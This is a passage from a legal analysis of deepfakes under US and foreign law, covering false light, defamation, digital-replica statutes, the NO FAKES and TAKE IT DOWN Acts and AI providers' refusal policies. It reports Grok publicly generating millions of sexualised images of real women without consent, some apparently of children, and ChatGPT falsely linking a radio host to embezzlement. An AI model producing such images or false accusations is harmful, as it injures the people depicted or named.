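Of the four most populous states, only California recognises false light claims. In *Cain v. Hearst* (1994), a prisoner complained that a newspaper had linked him to as many as eight killings. The Texas Supreme Court refused to recognise false light because it largely duplicated defamation without the same procedural safeguards for speakers. Florida's highest court gave similar reasons in *Jews for Jesus v. Rapp* (2008), in which a Jewish woman objected to a newsletter's account of her supposed conversion to Christianity. It directed her to defamation instead, noting that a statement can be defamatory if it lowers someone in the eyes of a substantial and respectable minority. New York allows privacy claims only under its statute, which covers uses in advertising and trade. The state's highest court once applied the statute to a flattering biography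 of the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn that contained invented dialogue and wartime heroics, but later decisions leave little room for such claims when the subject is newsworthy.

The Ohio Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Welling v. Weinfeld* (2007). It reasoned that some highly offensive lies do no measurable damage to a reputation, and that the internet had made such lies easier to spread. Realistic video strengthens that argument, because a fake clip of someone sobbing or soiling themselves doesn't accuse them of anything. But the objection from Texas and Florida still has force, because "highly offensive" is a vague standard for speech. A provider that copied it into a refusal policy would leave reviewers to judge taste. A rule listing specific humiliating depictions would be easier to apply consistently.

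### When a label works

Film studios adopted the familiar notice that all characters are fictitious largely because of the Youssoupoff case. MGM's Rasputin film had opened with a claim that some of its characters were still alive, which invited viewers to identify them. The notice has limited value, since it doesn't make a recognisable real person fictional. Claiming that a story is true can worsen a studio's legal position. Fortune reported in September 2024 that a judge had allowed a defamation suit against Netflix over the "true story" claim in its drama *Baby Reindeer*.

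American courts consider how a reasonable viewer would understand the whole publication, including any label. Two print cases show that a label or explanation may not be enough to correct a false impression. In *Stanton v. Metro Corp.* (2006), *Boston* magazine had put a teenager's photograph beside an article on teenage promiscuity, with small type explaining that the people pictured had no connection with the story. The federal appeals court let the case proceed because a reasonable reader might overlook the notice. In *Kaelin v. Globe Communications* (1998), a tabloid's front page announced "COPS THINK KATO DID IT!" shortly after O.J. Simpson was acquitted of murder. A second line said that Kato Kaelin, a witness at the trial, feared the police wanted him for perjury, and the article itself was on page 17. The appeals court held that neither the second line nor the article necessarily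 cured the impression left by the headline. A disclosure in a video's description may be similarly inadequate if viewers have to tap to open it.

Labels helped the defendant more in a dispute over a chatbot's answer. Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes how ChatGPT wrongly told the journalist Fred Riehl that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users about errors and Riehl had good reason to distrust the answer. The ruling also addressed OpenAI's own fault, but its reasoning about warnings covers a person who sees them and can check the answer. That reasoning would do much less to protect a video company if a user exported a clip and strangers saw it without any warning.

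The wording of a label matters as much as its position. "Made with AI" describes only how somebody produced the picture. A news programme might use AI to re-enact a real bribe, so a viewer could read the label and still believe the accusation. "This scene is fictional: the mayor never took this money" explicitly denies the accusation, whereas a label like "AI reconstruction of the mayor taking a bribe" presents the crime as fact. Sometimes the context shows that a scene is fictional without a label, as with obvious parody, which has separate constitutional protection under *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988).

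A sexual deepfake injures the person depicted whether or not it deceives anyone. Under the Florida Senate's *Altered sexual depictions; prohibited acts; penalties; applicability* (2026), a disclaimer in the video telling viewers that the person did not take part is no defence to criminal liability. Civil claims under the statute depend on the same violations, so a disclaimer is unlikely to defeat those either.

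### When someone crops the label

A stranger who crops out the label marking the comedian's sketch as fiction and reposts the clip as a leak has made a new statement, that the scene really happened. Cropping out the label is strong evidence that the stranger knew this was false.

The comedian is in a better position. At common law, an original publisher can be liable for repetition that they should have expected, but here the stranger changed the meaning. The mayor would also have to prove that the comedian intended viewers to take the scene as fact, or recklessly ignored the likelihood that they would. A claimant might argue that the comedian was reckless to label only the first second of a clip they knew people would copy, but the law on that point is unsettled. A label across the middle of the picture throughout the clip would be better evidence of good faith and harder to crop, but it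 would spoil some jokes.

People who reshare a video may have their own defence. Traditionally, anyone who repeats a defamatory statement is as responsible as the person who first made it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act changed this online by protecting users as well as companies from being treated as the publisher of someone else's content. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted another person's article in newsgroups. Someone who shares the cropped clip unchanged may therefore escape liability even if they suspect it is fake. If they add "Proof that the mayor is corrupt", they are responsible for those words, and the stranger who cropped the label is responsible for that change.

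The mayor can find the comedian most easily, but the comedian is usually the least to blame, and the stranger may be anonymous. The provider's records could help the comedian by showing that the original video had a label, but they will rarely identify the person who removed it.

### Megan Thee Stallion's case in Miami

Megan Pete, the rapper Megan Thee Stallion, sued the online commentator Milagro Cooper in October 2024. A California jury had convicted another rapper, Tory Lanez (legally Daystar Peterson), of shooting Pete in the feet, and Pete had testified against him. She alleged that Cooper, who had more than 100,000 followers, ran a smear campaign on Lanez's behalf. The defamation and deepfake claims were separate, though news coverage often called the case a deepfake defamation suit. The defamation verdict concerned three remarks accusing Pete of lying in court, according to the U.S.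 District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Verdict Form* (2025). Pete brought the deepfake claim, over a pornographic video, under Florida's statute on altered sexual depictions. She also claimed intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires extreme and outrageous conduct, and sought an order against cyberstalking.

In February 2025, Judge Cecilia Altonaga of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida had let the main claims in *Megan Pete v. Milagro Elizabeth Cooper* proceed. Her order applied *Milkovich* to Cooper's remarks about perjury. In one, Cooper only asked whether Pete had been "caught trying to deceive the courts again", but a reasonable person could take the question to imply that Pete had done so before. On actual malice, Pete had alleged that Cooper denied the shooting despite medical evidence of bullet fragments, and knowingly spread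 falsehoods at Peterson's direction. Those allegations went well beyond a failure to investigate.

Nothing in the order suggests that Cooper uploaded the deepfake. She "liked" a post containing it on X, which put the video on her public "Likes" page, and told followers "Go to my likes." Altonaga used dictionary definitions to conclude that this could count as exhibiting and presenting the video, and so as promoting it. *Liking Post That Contains Porn Deepfake Can Lead to Liability* (2025), published on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, pointed out that the outcome is unclear for someone who only presses "like".

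On 1 December 2025 the jury found Cooper liable on all three damages claims. It awarded $50,000 for the deepfake, $15,000 for defamation, $8,000 for emotional distress and $2,000 in punitive damages, according to Particle News. The deepfake accounted for two-thirds of the money. Pete had testified that she felt defeated "because the harm had been done", even though she knew the woman in the video was not her, the Miami Herald reported.

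Good Morning America reported that Altonaga then refused to enter judgment on the defamation claim because Pete had given no notice before suing, which cut the total to $59,000. Florida requires claimants to notify a media defendant at least five days before they sue, and the jury had classified Cooper as one. Almost six months later, on 29 May 2026, Altonaga reversed herself and restored the judgment to $75,000. According to AllHipHop's *Federal Judge Reinstates Megan Thee Stallion's Defamation Claim Against Milagro Gramz*, the trial record showed that Cooper had received payments and inside information from Peterson's side when she made the three statements, so she was not entitled to notice.

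Altonaga denied Pete an order restricting what Cooper could say in future. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Megan Thee Stallion's Request for Anti-"Cyberstalking" Injunction Against Online Defamer Denied* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Altonaga found the proposed order too broad, partly because it would have banned statements that no jury had yet found defamatory, and she considered the damages an adequate remedy for past conduct. Pete had also asked for a ban on promoting the deepfake, so even a successful claimant may have to rely on hosts, or bring another claim, to stop a video from spreading again.

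Cooper appealed and asked to delay payment. *Judge Says Milagro Gramz Must Come Up With Megan Thee Stallion's Money* (Watkins, 2026) reports that Altonaga refused unless Cooper posted adequate security, normally $82,500. On 11 September 2026, the judge let Pete register the judgment in Texas, where Cooper lives, according to Baller Alert's *Megan Thee Stallion Can Enforce $75K Milagro Gramz Judgment in Texas*. Pete can now begin collecting there while Cooper continues to contest the case.

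Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that long-standing general law can handle deepfakes and that legislatures should mostly resist writing new rules for each technology. The Miami case gives that argument mixed support. The jury found liability for emotional distress, an old claim, but most of the award came from a statute that Florida passed in 2022. Florida rejects false light claims, so Pete could not have relied on one.

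### AI-narrated gossip in Maryland

A video can defame someone without showing a synthetic likeness of them. The lawyer and former television judge Faith Jenkins Lattimore and her husband, the singer Kenny Lattimore, say they saw as many as 35 videos in 30 days in 2025, mostly speculating about marital conflict, divorce and Kenny Lattimore's sexuality. The ABA Journal reports that they are suing Willie L. Laney Jr., who runs the YouTube channel Black Celeb News, in Montgomery County, Maryland. They allege that he presented the channel's website as an independent outlet and narrated the videos with an AI-generated female voice, which helped hide his identity. Laney's lawyer says the case is about applying established standards to new ways of communicating. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

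*Kenny Lattimore and His Wife, Judge Faith, Expose People Spreading False Rumors* reports that the couple filed an earlier suit in Los Angeles in June 2025 over anonymous channels that had used AI-generated documents and altered audio clips to make stories seem real. An invented divorce filing is a much clearer assertion of fact than a narrator wondering aloud whether a couple is happy.

False light may still matter for speculation about someone's sexuality. Many courts no longer regard a false statement that someone is gay as damaging to their reputation, and a New York appeals court abandoned its old rule that it was in 2012. The person may still find it highly offensive for a stranger to publicise a false account of their private life. Maryland recognises false light, so the claim is available there in principle.

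A filter that detects only real faces would miss these videos, because the synthetic voice is not any real person's and the accusations are in the script. A provider of narration tools could check scripts for claims about named people, but it could not know whether a couple is really divorcing.

### The mayor clip as a leak

The leaked-footage post would support a strong defamation claim against its maker. It shows an identifiable official committing a crime, the meeting never happened, and the caption makes clear that the maker wants viewers to believe the footage. The maker knew all this, which satisfies even the actual malice standard. A false light claim would add little, and California courts often dismiss such claims as superfluous when a defamation claim covers the same facts.

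The mayor's case is weaker against a blogger who finds the clip and writes an excited post about it. The mayor loses if the blogger believed the clip was real, but a message from the blogger telling a friend that the hands looked wrong would be evidence of serious doubt. Such messages are often the deciding evidence of what a defendant knew. In Pete's case, Baller Alert reported that a magistrate judge found Cooper had deleted thousands of text messages. The judge authorised an instruction letting the jury draw an unfavourable inference from their loss.

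A real builder could also have a claim if viewers recognised them, either from their face or because only one firm in the town works for the council. Unless the builder is a public figure, most states would require them to prove only negligence, so the same blogger could be liable to the builder for failing to check, even if the mayor's claim would fail. A refusal policy that covered only famous names would therefore leave out the person with the easier claim.

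The legal claim depends on what the video shows. A clip of the mayor weeping uncontrollably at a podium might support a false light claim in California or Ohio but no claim in Texas. A clip of the mayor pulling a child from a river could in theory qualify as false light in the same way as the war hero's romance, though the mayor would struggle to persuade a jury that it was highly offensive.

### What the prompt reveals

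A provider can see an accusation more easily than the commercial purpose that matters in likeness cases, because the user usually has to describe the accusation.

| Fact the tests depend on | Evidence in the request | What emerges only later |
|---|---|---|
| The video is about a real person | A name, a photograph or a distinctive job and place | Whether viewers recognise a bystander such as the builder |
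| It shows a crime or other disgrace | Usually clear from the scene described | An accusation made only in the caption |
| The accusation is false | The provider knows the footage is synthetic, but not whether the event happened | Court records, witnesses and the person's own account |
| Viewers will take it as fact | Photorealism, and requests for a security-camera look | The label, the caption and the account that posts it |
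| Other people will see it | Nothing reliable | Where the user publishes it and how far it spreads |
| The claimant is a public official or figure | Often clear from the name | How a court classifies people who are known only locally |
| The publisher was at fault | Occasionally, wording that reveals a plan to deceive | Messages, warnings received and what a reposter believed |

If a prompt for the bribe scene also asks for a date stamp, a shaky hidden camera and no watermark, that is good evidence that the user wants viewers to believe the video is real. A comedian might want the date stamp and shaky camera for a sketch about leaked footage, but would have less reason to object to a watermark.

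## Checking the newer laws on digital replicas and sexual deepfakes

Suppose someone posts a generated clip, without a caption, of the mayor having lunch with the builder. The lunch never happened, and the mayor never agreed to appear in the clip. California's section 3344 still does not apply, because nobody is selling anything. A defamation claim would probably fail because nothing in the scene suggests the mayor did anything wrong, and few juries would find it highly offensive, as a false light claim requires.

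Recent statutes on digital replicas and sexual deepfakes drop some requirements of the older legal tests. Some don't require an advertisement, and some don't require a falsehood. Several also apply to companies that supply the tools used to make them.

### State laws on digital replicas

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, which took effect in July 2024, expanded a 1984 statute that had mainly covered advertising. Anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorise it, can now be liable even if nothing is for sale. The Act's definition of a voice includes a simulation, so Ford's agency could not have defended itself under this Act by showing that Bette Midler never sang in its commercial. The Act exempts news, satire and fleeting uses to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

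The Act also covers software. According to the law blog Byte Back, people can sue anyone who supplies a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness without consent. That includes an app that generates songs only in one star's voice, but probably not a general video generator, even if thousands of its users ask for the same star.

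Byte Back lists seven other states with laws on AI-generated replicas, which vary considerably in scope: California, Illinois, New York, Utah, Arkansas, Montana and Washington. California and New York both regulate performers' contracts. In each state, a clause allowing a digital replica is unenforceable if all three of these conditions hold: the replica would do work that the performer would otherwise have done in person, the contract lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and neither a lawyer nor a union negotiated for the performer. A young actor who signed away "all digital rights" without a lawyer or union would therefore not be bound to let a replica do work the actor would otherwise have done in person.

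Since 2025, California has prohibited using a digital replica of a deceased personality in a film, programme or sound recording without the rights holder's permission. The minimum award is $10,000. The law covers only people whose identity had commercial value when they died, and it exempts uses such as parody and documentary. New York's 2020 statute on dead performers was narrower. As first enacted, it covered replicas in scripted works and live musical performances if the public was likely to think someone had authorised them, and a conspicuous disclaimer in the credits was enough to avoid liability. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on consent from heirs or executors for commercial uses of a dead person's name, image or likeness.

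That month Hochul also signed a rule requiring advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers". According to Byte Back, it covers only generated performers who can't be recognised as a real performer, so it won't help the mayor.

### Denmark's proposal

In 2025 the Danish government proposed adding a likeness right to copyright law. The proposal would let people object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without their consent. They would not have to prove a sale or harm to their reputation. The protection would last until 50 years after death. Performers would get a separate right against imitations of their performances. The proposal would exempt satire and parody.

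Such a law would clearly cover the lunch clip. The government originally aimed for it to take effect on 31 March 2026. A provider with Danish users should confirm the final wording and start date before relying on the draft.

### What the NO FAKES Act would cover

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (S. 4591) would give every individual a federal right to authorise digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the bill's original text in June 2026, and the details below come from the amended version.

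A digital replica is a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person's voice or visual likeness. The performance must be one the person never gave, or a real one whose "fundamental character" someone has materially altered. Adding a confession to the mayor's real speech would almost certainly qualify, but removing a stumble would not. The definition would exclude Samsung's robot, which was not a realistic likeness of Vanna White, and the singer who imitated Midler, whose voice was not computer-generated.

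The bill can apply even without an advertisement or a false accusation. Someone who knowingly posts the lunch clip without the mayor's permission would be liable unless an exclusion applied. Making the clip and keeping it private would not be a violation. In a law firm's summary, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, Donaldson (2026) describes liability for people who "produce or distribute" a replica, but the amended text lists only making a replica available to the public and supplying certain tools.

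An ordinary poster is also liable only if they know that the clip is an unauthorised replica or deliberately avoid finding out. A blogger who shares the fake bribe believing it is real would not be liable, much as under the actual malice rule. The bill also protects people who produce a resemblance by pure coincidence, if the person depicted has no public recognition or their likeness has no commercial value, so the plumber in Buffalo whose face a generator happened to reproduce would have no federal claim.

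### Licences under the bill

The bill calls the right a property right, but living people can only license it, not sell it, and creditors cannot take it in bankruptcy. A licence from a living adult lasts no more than ten years and must be in writing, with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. The amended text requires the individual's own signature, whereas the version introduced in May would have accepted an authorised representative's.

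A licence for someone under 18 can last at most five years, ends when they turn 18 if that comes sooner, and must be approved by a court. Union agreements that cover digital replicas can set different rules. A replica made under a valid licence can still be used on the licence's terms after the licence expires, so a film does not have to cut a scene that contains one.

These conditions address much of Jennifer Rothman's objection to outright transfers, and they would have helped the voice actors who sued Lovo. A provider could adopt the same conditions now, whatever happens to the bill. A consent record with a signature, a stated use and an end date is easy to check.

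The right would last ten years after death. The holder could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, by showing that authorised public use of the voice or likeness had continued. Keeping an old recording on sale would be enough. The Copyright Office would publish a directory of renewed rights, but registration during the first ten years would be voluntary, so a missing entry would not prove that a recently dead actor's face was free to use.

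### Exclusions, tools and penalties

The bill excludes several uses:

- news, public affairs and sports coverage in which the replica is the subject or is materially relevant to it
- documentary, historical or biographical portrayals, even partly fictionalised ones, unless they give the false impression that the person really took part
- bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody, where the use is consistent with the public interest
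- fleeting or negligible uses
- relevant advertisements for any of these works

None of the exclusions applies to a replica depicting sexually explicit conduct.

A notice that AI made the video, or that nobody authorised it, is not a defence, but it can matter indirectly. A documentary maker who labels a reconstruction of the mayor's lunch is less likely to create a false impression that the footage is authentic, and so more likely to stay within the documentary exclusion. The same notice doesn't help the camera company, because its advertisement is not a documentary.

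Under a safe harbour for general-purpose generators, a company is not liable for its users' replicas merely because it supplied the tool. It loses that protection if the tool is primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", has little other commercial purpose, or is promoted for that use. A site that advertises videos of LeBron James would be at risk. A "nudify" service, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a sexual image, might argue that this exception does not apply because the service works on any photograph and identifies nobody in advance.

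Under the bill, platforms that mainly host users' uploads would become liable only after a proper notice or a court order, or if they deliberately avoid receiving one. They would then have to remove the material as soon as feasible, along with later uploads that match its digital fingerprint. The bill imposes no general duty to monitor. It would count as an intellectual property law, so Section 230 immunity would not apply.

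A successful claimant could recover their actual losses plus the violator's profits, or the following amounts if they are higher:

| Violator | Publishing an unauthorised replica | Supplying a prohibited tool |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per product |
| Company that isn't an online service | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
| Online service that tried in good faith to follow the rules on notices | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
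| Online service that made no such effort | $5,000 per display or copy, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per product |

In the bottom row, 150 displays of one clip would reach the maximum. Claimants would have three years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the violation, compared with one year under New York's privacy statute.

The bill would preempt, or displace, state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, except for claims that already existed on 2 January 2025 and claims under state statutes on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. Tennessee's ELVIS Act would survive, as Donaldson notes, so a provider would have to follow it as well as the federal rules. This weakens the sponsors' argument that the bill would set one standard for the country.

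### The dispute over satire

The committee approved the bill unanimously, by voice vote, on 18 June 2026. But Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported that four senators, including Ted Cruz and Alex Padilla, raised concerns, mostly about free speech. NetChoice, a technology industry group, warned that the bill would push platforms to remove lawful content, while TikTok and YouTube supported it. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, lists OpenAI among the endorsers, alongside the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the main record companies.

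On 30 September, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected, arguing that the bill might cover satire from sites such as The Onion, or AI images like those President Trump shares on social media, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Blackburn replied that the bill posed no threat to free speech and would help against online scams. Chris Coons, the lead sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". The Senate could still hold an ordinary vote, but if the bill has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors must start again.

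Judging by the bill's text alone, the sponsors have the stronger argument about what courts would do. The bill expressly excludes satire, and a judge would also have to apply the First Amendment. The critics make a better case about what would happen before any judge saw the video. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) says in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add "another layer of internet censorship" without targeting the real privacy harms.

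If the mayor sends a notice about the comedian's sketch of the mayor's bribe, the host must decide whether the sketch is bona fide satire. The host loses almost nothing by removing it, while leaving it up is safe only if a court later agrees that it was satire. The bill reduces a host's exposure if the host reasonably but wrongly believes that a clip is not a digital replica, but not if it makes a reasonable mistake about satire. To get the sketch restored, the comedian would have to sign a statement in front of a notary and then wait at least 14 days, by which time the sketch may no longer be topical.

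The amended bill sets a penalty of at least $25,000 for anyone who sends a notice without considering in good faith whether an exclusion applies. That might deter a mayor with a lawyer, though the comedian would have to sue to collect it. Extending the reasonable-mistake provision to satire would address much of Cruz's objection without removing the right.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress moved faster on sexual material. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) notes that every state had some law against sharing intimate images without consent, but many of those laws did not cover images made with software. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, covers both genuine images and what it calls digital forgeries.

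The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate forgery of an identifiable adult without their consent. Prosecutors must also prove that the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm, including psychological harm. The maximum prison sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

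The *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, as passed by the U.S. Senate, defines consent as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation, or coercion. Under the bill, agreeing to the making of an intimate image does not count as agreeing to its publication.

A separate part of the Act requires platforms to give people a way to report intimate images published without consent, and to remove an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) had written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, the week before to remind them of it. The duty covers websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for user-generated content, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*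 (2026), and each violation can cost $53,088.

The platform rules give hosts even more reason to remove material than the NO FAKES Act would. The law protects a host that removes an image in good faith, even if the image is lawful, and gives the person who posted it no counter-notice. This is easier to defend for sexual images, because a woman may lose her job if a forged nude of her stays online for two weeks, while a comedian whose sketch is removed for that long loses an audience. But the same process could also remove a lawful news photograph or a consenting performer's work.

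### Enforcement so far

In the week enforcement began, the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, saying they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal. The agency did not say that offering a nudify tool was itself unlawful, because the Act punishes publishing a forgery and failing to remove one. A nudify service that added a working complaint form might comply with the platform rules and still sell the same product. In September the agency was still asking the public to report platforms that ignored the deadline (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

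Criminal enforcement has gone further. In June 2026, TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reported that the department had seized web domains that carried forged sexual images and videos. On 8 September, an Ohio man, James Strahler, became the first person convicted under the Act to be sentenced, and received 15 years in prison. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that he harassed women he knew, and their relatives, with real and generated images. He also posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. The new Act has two- and three-year maximums, so it cannot explain most of his sentence. Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse.

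Strahler's case also shows how easily a determined abuser can switch tools. He had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio.

### Grok and the bans on nudify tools

The largest known episode involved Grok, a mainstream chatbot made by xAI, the sister company of the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began replying to women's photographs and asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the results publicly in the same thread. The same business was both provider and host, so nobody reviewed the images before they were published.

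The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced on X over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not examine the prompts, so its estimate does not separate out images of real people who had not consented. The New York Times separately counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The two estimates use different definitions and periods, but even the lower one is about 200,000 images a day.

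Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened its own on 26 January. California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop producing sexual deepfakes. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which made users easier to identify but did not establish whether the people depicted had consented. Within days, it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

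The TAKE IT DOWN Act would have been of limited use against the images Grok produced. The platform duty was not yet in force, and the Act's definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual activity, which excludes most pictures of a woman in a bikini. A refusal policy that copied this definition would have allowed much of Grok's output. The policy needs to cover edits that undress or sexualise a real person, even if the result does not show nudity.

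Other legislatures have targeted both the making of such images and the tools themselves. In February 2026, Britain brought into force an offence of creating, or asking someone to create, an intimate image of an adult without consent. The European Union amended its AI Act to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate depictions of identifiable people without their consent. Under EU negotiators' May 2026 agreement, the ban covers systems built for that purpose and systems whose suppliers release them without reasonable safeguards against such output, and companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The safeguards rule is the important one for mainstream providers because a general video generator can break it without advertising a nudify feature, whereas the ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES Act focus mainly on what a tool is designed or promoted to do.

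Minnesota has also banned nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudify apps and Grok's conduct but considers the Minnesota law clearly unconstitutional because it is so broad. American legislators are less free than European ones to ban such software, because a ban can also restrict lawful images that people make with it.

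### Consent and labels

Labeling a sexual deepfake "AI-generated" corrects a false belief about whether the event happened, but it does not undo the wrong of exposing someone sexually to strangers against their will. That wrong does not depend on deception. Publishing a real intimate video of a former partner without consent is a crime even though the video is authentic. Megan Pete's testimony in Miami described the same kind of injury from exposure.

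The federal crime leaves slightly more room to argue that a label is a defense than Florida's statute or the NO FAKES Act does, because a digital forgery must be "indistinguishable" from an authentic image to a reasonable person viewing it as a whole. A defendant could claim that a large "FAKE" stamp makes the difference obvious. Prosecutors could reply that the stamp doesn't make the body look any less real. Rule-writers have no reason to rely on the defendant's argument, since labelling a sexual deepfake wouldn't prevent the main injury.

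The other elements of the federal crime are a poor basis for a refusal policy, because a provider can't observe intent, harm or publication when a prompt arrives. It can ask whether the depicted person consented. For adults, consent should therefore determine whether the provider generates the image, even though a prosecutor would need to prove more. This rule will occasionally block lawful speech, such as a crude nude caricature of a politician that a court might treat as a matter of public concern. A realistic generator can still refuse that image, since the satirist can draw it instead.

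### Why consent is irrelevant for minors

The TAKE IT DOWN Act drops the consent element for minors. National Law Review explains that prosecutors must instead prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which supported the Act, confirms in *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact* that the rule covers both real images and forgeries.

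Federal child pornography law, which is older and much harsher, also covers images altered so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in sexual conduct. Another Ohio man, Austin Pittman, received 14 years for distributing genuine abuse images and using AI to make new ones from pictures of real children he had access to, according to *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison*, from the same U.S. Attorney's Office.

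A child cannot give legally valid consent to a sexual depiction, and a parent cannot give it for them. The law disregards a child's agreement because an adult can easily obtain it through pressure, affection or money. The NO FAKES Act lets a court approve a minor's licence for a film role, but no court can approve a licence for a sexual depiction of a child.

The law is more complicated for sexual images of children who do not exist. Cole reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court panel held that the First Amendment protects possessing such AI-generated images at home. The defendant still faced charges for producing and distributing them. The ruling limits what the government may punish in a private home, but it does not give anyone a right to have a company generate the images. A provider also cannot reliably tell whether a realistic child's face belongs to a real child. Its rule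 should therefore bar sexual depictions of anyone who appears to be a minor, and its consent check should not override that rule.

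## Leaving room for parody, politics, news and drama

A generator that refused to reproduce any recognisable face or voice would stop most of the fakes described so far, but it would also block the satire and re-enactments that US law usually allows without the subject's permission. A politician with a veto over their own depiction would use it against critics. A blanket rule would also block depictions of people who want to be depicted. For example, the actor Val Kilmer lost his voice to throat cancer and returned to speaking roles with an AI clone of it, according to Preminger and Kugler's *The Right of Publicity Can Save Actors from Deepfake Armageddon* (2024).

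Courts have no single test for telling a protected portrayal from a misuse of someone's identity. They developed the tests they do use in cases about drawings, comics, games and films, and some of those tests are poorly suited to realistic video.

### Changing the likeness

The artist Gary Saderup drew the Three Stooges in charcoal and sold the portrait on prints and T-shirts. The company that owned the comedians' publicity rights sued him. In *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), California's Supreme Court borrowed the idea of transformative use from copyright law. Under this test, a court asks whether the likeness is raw material for something new or "the very sum and substance of the work". Saderup's portrait was skilful but conventional, and the court thought its value came mainly from the Stooges' fame. He had to hand over $75,000 in profits. The judges contrasted his work with Andy Warhol's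 silkscreens of celebrities, which they read as a comment on celebrity itself.

The same court applied the test to a comic book in *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003). The musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter, brothers with long white hair, objected to two half-human, half-worm villains called Johnny and Edgar Autumn. DC Comics won because it had turned the brothers into fantastical characters. A fan who wanted a picture of the Winters would not have bought the comic as a substitute.

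Electronic Arts lost two cases over its college football games because it had copied real players so closely. The games named no players, but in *Hart v. Electronic Arts* (2013), the game's Rutgers quarterback had Ryan Hart's height, weight, shirt number and hometown, and wore a wristband on the same arm. A federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for Hart. It reasoned that the digital Hart played college football in a realistic stadium, as the real one had, and that letting users edit the avatar was not enough to protect the company. Later that year, another appeals court also ruled 2–1 against Electronic Arts in a case brought by Sam Keller, a former Arizona State quarterback.

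Photorealistic video generators also offer their customers fidelity. Someone who generates an exact likeness of the mayor can't point to any change in the face, so the defence has to rest on what the rest of the video adds. Judge Thomas Ambro, dissenting in *Hart*, argued that courts should weigh the whole work, not just the avatar. Even under the majority's approach, the comedian has a better case than Electronic Arts did, because the sketch puts the mayor in an invented scene to make a point, while the games showed athletes doing what had made them famous. A generated clip of a singer giving an ordinary concert would be much closer to the games.

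If courts applied the test strictly, a truthful biography would also fail, because a biographer tries to depict the subject accurately. Courts judge factual works under other rules.

### News and true stories

California's section 3344 exempts news and public affairs, and the judge-made right has a similar exception. In 1995 a California court let the *San Jose Mercury News* sell posters of its own front pages showing the quarterback Joe Montana, because the pages had reported newsworthy events. New York's courts have gone further. In *Messenger v. Gruner + Jahr* (2000), a magazine for teenagers had used photographs of a 14-year-old model to illustrate a letter about a drunken sexual encounter. The state's highest court rejected her privacy claim, even though readers might have assumed she wrote the letter, because the pictures had a real relationship to a newsworthy article and the article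 was not an advertisement in disguise.

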